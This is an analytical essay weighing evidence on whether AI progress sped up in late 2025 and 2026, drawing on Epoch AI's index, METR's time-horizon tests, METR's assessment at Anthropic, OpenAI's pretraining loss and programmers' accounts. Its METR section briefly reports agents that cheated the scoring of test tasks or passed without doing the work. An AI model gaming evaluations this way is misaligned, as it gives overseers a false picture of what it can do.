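Epoch AI fits the line only to models that held the top score on release, so a model that never led will usually fall below it. But Opus 4.5 is far below the line, and even the top of its interval is 1.6 points under. Epoch AI's later refit raised Opus 4.5 to 152, which narrows the gap but does not put the model above the line. The ECI therefore shows no jump in general ability that would explain what programmers noticed in Opus 4.5.

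GPT-5.5 Pro is the model furthest above the trend line, though neither Karpathy nor Willison names it as a turning point. It beat the previous leader by 3.2 points in seven weeks, compared with about 1.9 expected from the trend. Fable 5, which Willison does name, scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. Many users would have seen a much larger difference, because the best model in OpenAI's ordinary line was GPT-5.5. It scored 158.7, 3.8 points below Fable 5.

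The gaps are also larger among Anthropic's own models. Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points more than Opus 4.1, released 111 days earlier; the industry trend would have given 4.3 over that period. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. Someone who used only Claude would have seen two sizeable jumps at about the dates Willison gives. The best score in the industry rose fairly evenly, so part of what that user noticed was Anthropic catching up.

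#### How often the lead changes

Thirteen reasoning models took the top score between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one, Fable 5, from Anthropic. The lead passed from one company to another five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 overtook it, while o1 had led for 104 days. Opus 4.5 never led, because Gemini 3 Pro came out six days earlier with a higher score.

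Since GPT-5, new models have taken the lead more often but raised the top score by less each time. A new leader arrived every 66 days on average before GPT-5 and added 2.7 points, compared with every 44 days and 1.8 points afterwards. The top score therefore rose at almost the same rate in both periods, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5.

Progress was uneven within those averages, most of all in the period Karpathy described. The top score rose by only 0.3 points between 7 August and 17 November 2025. Then Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 155.1 on 11 December. The score had gained 4.8 points in a little over three weeks, which is about four months of progress at the trend rate. On a chart of the best available score, this looks like a step at the time Karpathy identified.

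By mid-November the top score was nearly four points below the trend since 2024. Anyone who tried the best models in October and again over Christmas would have found a large difference, but it followed three unusually slow months, and the December model only brought the top score back to the trend.

#### A yardstick for the autumn models

The September 2026 data end with models released on 13 August. Fable 5 still led then, but the top score was two points below the trend line because no model had beaten it in 65 days. That gap is within the normal range.

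Epoch AI extends the trend to January 2027, so later models can be compared with it. The projected score is 167.9 on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and 168.2 on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new leader on 17 November runs from about 165 to 174. It is wide because it accounts for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the slope and the scatter of models around the line. A score of 170 would be consistent with either the old trend or a modest step. A single release would be clear evidence of a break only if it scored above 174.

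### METR's time horizons

The ECI mixes coding with mathematics, science and other subjects, so METR's tasks are closer to what programming agents do. But METR's tasks are harder to keep up to date, as METR found when it revised them.

For the January 2026 version of its task suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and in others an agent could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the old tasks, the switch alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. METR attributes most of the overall change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

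METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models after updating its test. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell about 20 percent, from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The update was reasonable, but it made progress look faster with no change in the models.

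There is stronger evidence for acceleration than that one revision. On both suites, METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 109 days (old suite) or 89 days (new suite) when it counts only models since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong discussion, puts growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It also includes a prediction that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' computing power and can no longer grow so quickly.

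A statistician's re-analysis suggests that the horizons may even understate the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

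In METR's January figures, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes with the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about four doublings at 174 days each. About three of those doublings fell in the easy range. The horizon then grew to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5, at 113 days per doubling, all in the harder range. If Fithian is right, the models made the harder gains faster than the easy ones. That runs against Lewis's suspicion that the move to longer tasks makes progress look quicker than it is. It supports Epoch AI's finding that the slope changed at about the time reasoning models arrived, but it has little bearing on whether the slope changed again in late 2025.

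#### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Opus 4.5 set a record in December 2025 with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The model could complete longer tasks about half the time, but the length of task a user could mostly rely on it to finish had not increased. This makes it harder to explain the December change by reliability, although the 80 percent figure is itself fragile because it is sensitive to careless failures on short tasks.

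METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 has changed little since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's October 2026 data file, gives 4.9 hours with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 and a half hours. On 3 March it announced that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, still with a very wide interval. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thinks this one result did much to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating that winter, and he concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

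#### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With few failures left among those tasks, the upper end of the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. METR had doubled the number of long tasks in the suite only weeks before, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

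METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. It then had no time horizons for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says its capacity is limited because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and reviewers have to check by hand for agents that cheated the scoring. In October, the page's latest logged update was still the one from May. The original series therefore stops before Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and does not cover the second of Willison's three turning points.

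Longer tasks are one remedy, but they are hard to produce. METR's Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Cotra doubted that colleagues could write similar new software tasks hard enough to find the agents' true limit. Timing people on tasks that last weeks would also be slow and expensive.

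METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR included more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

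#### Tests and real work

That contrast supports an older complaint about the time horizon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and leave out coordination with others, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges much of the first point. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it.

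By October 2026, agents inside OpenAI succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of real research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Almost a year earlier, Opus 4.5 had already passed half of the tasks in METR's tests that take people nearly five hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between real work and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening. If so, even an accurate time horizon would be a poor guide to when agents became useful, since it could double steadily while daily work improved at a different pace.

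### How large a step could go unnoticed

Time horizons are too imprecise to test Karpathy's date. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans almost two doublings, or more than eight months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans nearly four doublings, or about 16 months. Either model could have been far ahead of the trend or well behind it.

The ECI allows a tighter check if the trend line is fitted only to models released before the ones being tested. A straight line fitted to the seven leaders from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, which was the last leader before November 2025, rises 12.7 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro falls exactly on the extension of that line. The next five leaders are all above it, GPT-5.5 Pro by 3.2 points and Fable 5 by 2.4. A separate line fitted to Gemini 3 Pro and those five rises about 17 points a year.

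This is the ECI's strongest evidence for faster progress after November 2025, but it is weak. Seven scores, each uncertain by two or three points, don't give a precise slope, and the last one came during the slow autumn, which lowers it. The result also depends on where the series is divided, since dividing it at GPT-5 gave nearly equal rates on either side. After Fable 5, the gain stalled for at least two months.

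Even at face value, the excess puts the best models of spring 2026 only two to three months ahead of the earlier trend. These scores would clearly show a jump on the scale of a year's progress, and they don't. A larger jump in coding alone could still barely move an index built from 41 benchmarks.

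## Evidence of faster progress inside the companies

The public scores are consistent with a modest speed-up after November 2025, but they cover only the models that companies choose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI also test models they never release, and they keep records of their training runs. During 2026 both companies gave outsiders access to some of this evidence. It shows a larger acceleration than Epoch AI's index does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

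### Mythos on two scales

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal benchmarks. Anthropic can use it to score a model before release, but people outside the company can't rerun the tests. Until spring 2026, the AECI rose at much the same rate as Epoch AI's index. A straight line through eight of Anthropic's models, ending with Opus 4.6, climbs 13.6 points a year, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the technical report published with the model). In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

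In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described the gain as about six months of progress in two. But outside analysts who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos at about 161, only slightly above Epoch AI's trend of about 159.5 for early April. Todd thinks even 161 is slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

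Todd guessed that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives the top of Epoch AI's. One of his readers pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted. The tests were therefore identical, and only the trend lines differed. Anthropic's line runs through its own models, and Epoch AI's runs through the leading models from any company. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, which was 2.2 points below Epoch AI's line. The rise from there to about 161 in two months equals about five months of progress at the industry's rate, so the jump appears on both scales. It took Anthropic from slightly behind the industry to slightly ahead.

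Todd considered four explanations and found three the most plausible. Mythos could be a fluke, since a single model has little effect on a trend. Anthropic could have been catching up. Or Mythos could be unusually large. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as big, and no company can repeat such an increase every two months. Any of these three causes would produce a one-time jump at most.

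His other two explanations imply that the faster progress will last. One is that models may be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months. A reader objected that junior developers who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a million-line project as well as senior developers. The other is that Claude may have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

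Todd doubted that AI's help with research explained the faster progress, because the productivity gains seemed too small. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the true figure was about 1.6. Because progress also depends on computing power, a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress. Anthropic also built Mythos before its staff could use it, with help from weaker models such as Opus 4.6.

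Opus 4.7 gives some support to the size explanation. Anthropic released it after Mythos Preview, yet it scored only about one point above the old trend line, so whatever raised Mythos Preview's score did not raise the cheaper tier's nearly as much.

Todd also suggested watching whether the next big releases would beat Epoch AI's trend. Those that followed Mythos stayed close to it. Another result to watch was METR's 80 percent time horizon for Mythos, which Todd expected to be about 6 hours if the model represented six months of progress in two months. He did not use the 50 percent horizon because the same method predicted 40 hours, and the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours.

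He also proposed watching Anthropic's revenue, and his figures show how combined totals can mislead. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the acceleration in the total came from Anthropic's growing share of it. Measures of capability can mislead in the same way when one company overtakes another.

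### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Answering Todd's questions required access to Anthropic's own data, which METR got. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and counts of code merged by Anthropic staff, and they held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis.

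METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would be hard to distinguish from no change. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

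The October 2025 break falls a few weeks before Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's index supports Karpathy and Willison better than Epoch AI's does. Anthropic's progress probably did change that autumn.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute may still be contributing to progress by growing at its earlier rate. This makes it less likely that an unusually large training run caused the whole year's acceleration, although one could still have made Mythos better than models released around the same time.

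METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is uncertain. Anthropic is now progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and if the guess is right, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant and only slightly by doing projects on its own. METR treated the staff's estimates of their own speed-up as very weak evidence.

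Code volume can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if each line is as good and as concise as it used to be, every economic model in the analysis implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The assumption about quality and concision is the weak point, because an agent can easily write three lines where a person would write one. Doubling a researcher's output also wouldn't double the pace of research, since experiments still need computing power.

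METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR assumed, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, more automation of research could speed up progress again, and the AECI has at times understated the growth in models' effect on real work.

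The focus on checkable tasks matters most to anyone who wants to know what models can do in daily use. Naam notes that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This evidence comes from a different company and a different measure, but it makes it plausible that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast on well-specified tests and by less on messy work.

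#### What Anthropic removed

METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as long as METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

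Readers can see the conclusions and the AECI figures, but most of the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted. They can't test whether something else explains the 80 percent share, or check the claim that no serious bottleneck is in sight for the next twelve months. METR is not confident about bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed data. It says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

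Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though Anthropic would also have commercial reasons for the redactions. METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had a more conservative picture of that acceleration.

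The result changed the views of people who had expected less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Models that the public can't use

Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration rose through the autumn as it added newer models to the data. The estimate was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included recent models that Anthropic had not released.

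METR calls these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They matter because a single jump and a faster rate of progress look alike until later models arrive. With only the public models, Anthropic's record can be read as one jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Zvi considers this reading valid, though he never found it convincing. If it were right, later models would stay about as far above the old trend line as Mythos was. The unreleased models are even further above it, so faster progress fits better than a single jump.

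The extra evidence probably comes mostly from the two latest models. Anthropic's August risk report put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, little more than a month's progress at the old rate. But Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal model a full set of general skills. If so, the AECI understates what Model 2 can do in research. A later model can also do worse at the same job, as Mythos 5 did compared with Mythos Preview.

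Consistent dating also matters. A chart that dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training would place the newest too early. At the old rate, scores rose by more than a point a month, so with so few recent models, this error could noticeably steepen the line.

No programmer outside Anthropic has used Models 2 to 4. These models are evidence of what the company can build and perhaps of what it will release next. They can't be the reason Claude Code seemed to start working in late 2025, because Anthropic had not yet trained them.

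### Whether Anthropic was catching up

In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had one roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic had one in late 2025. Both may have come from reasoning training, which OpenAI adopted first. If so, Anthropic's doubling would be a delayed gain from an existing technique, and poor evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research.

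Several results fit this. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The slopes of the lines fitted to Epoch AI's index before and after November 2025 differ by a similar factor, about 1.3, though the lines rest on very few models. METR also concedes that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025.

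The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break that METR found. For the same technique to have produced a late gain, Anthropic must have used it sparingly at first and expanded it that autumn. This is possible, since companies did increase their reinforcement learning over that period. The internal records that METR saw would help settle the question, but Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from public view.

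A company that is catching up should also slow to the industry's pace once it draws level. Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index with Fable 5 in June 2026, but the estimates of its acceleration kept rising as METR added models that Anthropic finished afterwards. Catching up is therefore a good explanation for the acceleration in late 2025 but a weaker one for summer 2026. METR's account is similar, giving causes other than AI a large role at first and AI a growing role later.

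### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of internal evidence in November 2026. Companies train a model in two broad stages. During pretraining it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, and afterwards, largely through reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and carry out instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went. Developers set aside text that the model has not seen and average its surprise at each token:

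loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | the text before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity". If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent.

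In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses measured on OpenAI's own code. Microsoft then tested one of its models on the same text:

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
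| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's record. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

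The slow early trend line averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.022 a year for three and a half years, or about 0.08 in total, which equals the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining strength then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

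A long flat stretch followed by a steep fall may mean that delayed work arrived all at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have applied that research in several larger training runs in quick succession. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the early rate and far less than seven times it.

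OpenAI similarly attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. By contrast, METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI and none to faster growth in compute. The two companies may have accelerated for different reasons, so a single cause may not explain progress across the industry.

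#### What loss measures

Unlike benchmark scores, loss doesn't saturate in the usual way. Pachocki notes that tests which challenged GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, while loss still distinguishes today's models. But loss can't reach zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, and about a quarter if it were 0.30. The sevenfold figure compares rates of improvement in loss, so it doesn't mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

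The data may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token can rise without the model getting worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the models could have improved during some of the flat stretch. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests companies might need to report loss per byte of text instead. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Zvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

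Pretraining loss's largest gap as a measure of progress is everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, emphasises that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code, among other things. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress on Epoch AI's recent trend, but almost none of it shows up in the loss.

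Loss is therefore a poor measure of the change that programmers noticed around December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out that month with a base model not much better at prediction than GPT-4's, and OpenAI's steep fall in loss began about two months later. If OpenAI's coding agents did start to work that winter, the improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, or from the harness.

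## How small gains can feel like a sudden change

The public scores are consistent with at most a few months of extra progress in late 2025, yet several experienced programmers reorganised their work within weeks. A threshold effect could explain both, if a small improvement made the models good enough to change how these programmers worked. In that case, the programmers who describe a turning point should disagree about its date, because they did different work and had used different tools before.

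### What the programmers reported

In October 2025 Karpathy said of AI agents that "they just don't work", The Decoder reported. In November he still did about 80 percent of his coding by hand, with help from autocomplete, and left 20 percent to agents. In December the shares reversed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example of a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain English description. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend. He handed over most of his coding even though he still had to correct the agents, which made subtle conceptual mistakes, acted on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicated their solutions.

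Willison's November 2025 turning point was about his everyday coding problems, which Opus 4.5 mostly got right in Claude Code. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex. But he was less sure when Opus 4.5 came out. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes spending two days using a preview of the model to make large-scale changes to one of his own projects. When the preview expired with work still to do, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He didn't doubt that Opus 4.5 was better, but he couldn't point to a task that showed it.

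Six weeks later, Willison had changed his mind. In January 2026 he wrote that the models had become incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line". This is the threshold account, and it comes from the person most associated with the claim of a sudden change. According to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), he was by then impressed that the models could run very long sessions without getting worse. A programmer who supervises closely, as Willison did in November, may not see that difference, because they catch both models' mistakes before they spread.

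Peter Steinberger, who created the PDF software PSPDFKit, describes two changes in *What Changed Since May*, which he wrote soon after GPT-5.2 came out. He calls GPT-5 the "real unlock", though he needed a few weeks after its release to see it. He had come from Claude Code, where he was used to fixing the agent's fixes. He also calls the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive". His evidence is how often his agents used oracle, a tool he had built about a month earlier that let a stuck agent consult the slower GPT-5 Pro. They needed it several times a day before GPT-5.2 and a few times a week afterwards.

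His other example is VibeTunnel, a program he wrote so that he could code from his phone. Earlier in 2025 he had asked models to rewrite a core part in a different programming language, and they consistently failed. With GPT-5.2, he gave Codex a two-sentence prompt, and it delivered a working conversion after more than five hours. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. That was almost 5 points more than GPT-5.1. A gain of that size could still feel "massive" to Steinberger if many of his jobs were just beyond what GPT-5.1 could do.

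Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, wrote a reference entry on the episode, *November Inflection* (2026). It credits Opus 4.5 in particular, along with the Claude Code harness, but doesn't describe any task Fowler did himself. Its example is Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last code by hand sometime in late 2025. Tornhill didn't realise at the time that it was his last, which suggests that his habits changed and he dated the change afterwards. The entry also places GPT-5.2 in November, as Willison did in January, although OpenAI released it in December, so several releases were already being remembered as one event.

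Willison's second turning point is a different kind of improvement. By June 2026 he already relied on agents for his work. With Fable 5, he found that he could define a goal, supply the tools and let the model reach it by "brute force". When he asked it to help with a display glitch in Safari, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to find the cause. He dates the change to June and July because US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable after three days, and it returned on 1 July.

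The third, in September and October, is about 3D modelling and games. In August, Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that played poorly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's version became dull after 90 seconds. He then told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game much more fun, and it did so over 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he changed the game and the instruction as well as the model.

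He can't decide whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth. In three weeks he used it to publish eight releases of his own software, some addressing problems he had been thinking about or putting off for years. A backlog like this may make it hard for him to judge. Programmers accumulate jobs that no model can yet do, and the first model able to do them clears several years' worth at once. The writer Paul Ford had the same experience in November 2025, when Claude Code began finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. Once fewer such jobs remain, an equally large improvement seems smaller.

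### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose a job consists of n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the job, and mistakes are independent of each other. Then:

probability of finishing the job = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |

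Each row's error rate is half that of the row above. From the top row to the bottom, the success rate on a single step rises by 1.5 percentage points. Someone who gives the agent ten-step jobs would see a moderate improvement, and someone with 500-step jobs would still think agents were useless. For someone with 100-step jobs, an agent that nearly always failed would now succeed more than half the time.

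The decision to delegate adds a sharper edge. Say a job takes an hour by hand, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job by hand anyway:

expected time = 20 + (1 − probability of success) × 60

At 98 percent reliability per step, a 100-step job takes 72 minutes on average with the agent, which is longer than doing it without the agent. The average falls to 58 minutes at 99 percent and 44 minutes at 99.5 percent. The agent saves time once it succeeds on more than a third of such jobs. A sensible programmer would therefore delegate almost none of them just below that point and almost all of them just above it, much as Karpathy's shares reversed between November and December.

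But the time saved doesn't jump. At 99 percent it is only two minutes in an hour. For the change to feel large, people also have to test agents only occasionally. Someone who gave up on them at 98 percent and tried again at 99.5 would go from losing 12 minutes a job to saving 16, without seeing the gradual improvement in between. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, fits this pattern. For two years he had tried AI coding occasionally and thought it "garbage", then tried it again in January 2026 and found it astonishing.

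### Agents that repair their mistakes

An agent that runs the tests after each change can notice some of its mistakes and undo them. If it makes an error at a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is e × (1 − r). An agent that errs at 2 percent of steps and repairs nothing finishes 13 percent of 100-step jobs. It finishes 37 percent if it repairs half of its errors, 61 percent if it repairs three-quarters, and 82 percent if it repairs nine in ten. Better error repair can therefore produce the whole improvement in the table, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

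That would fit Karpathy's description, which emphasises coherence and tenacity more than accuracy. Willison likewise told LeadDev that models still introduce errors, but that asking them to fix one is now trivial.

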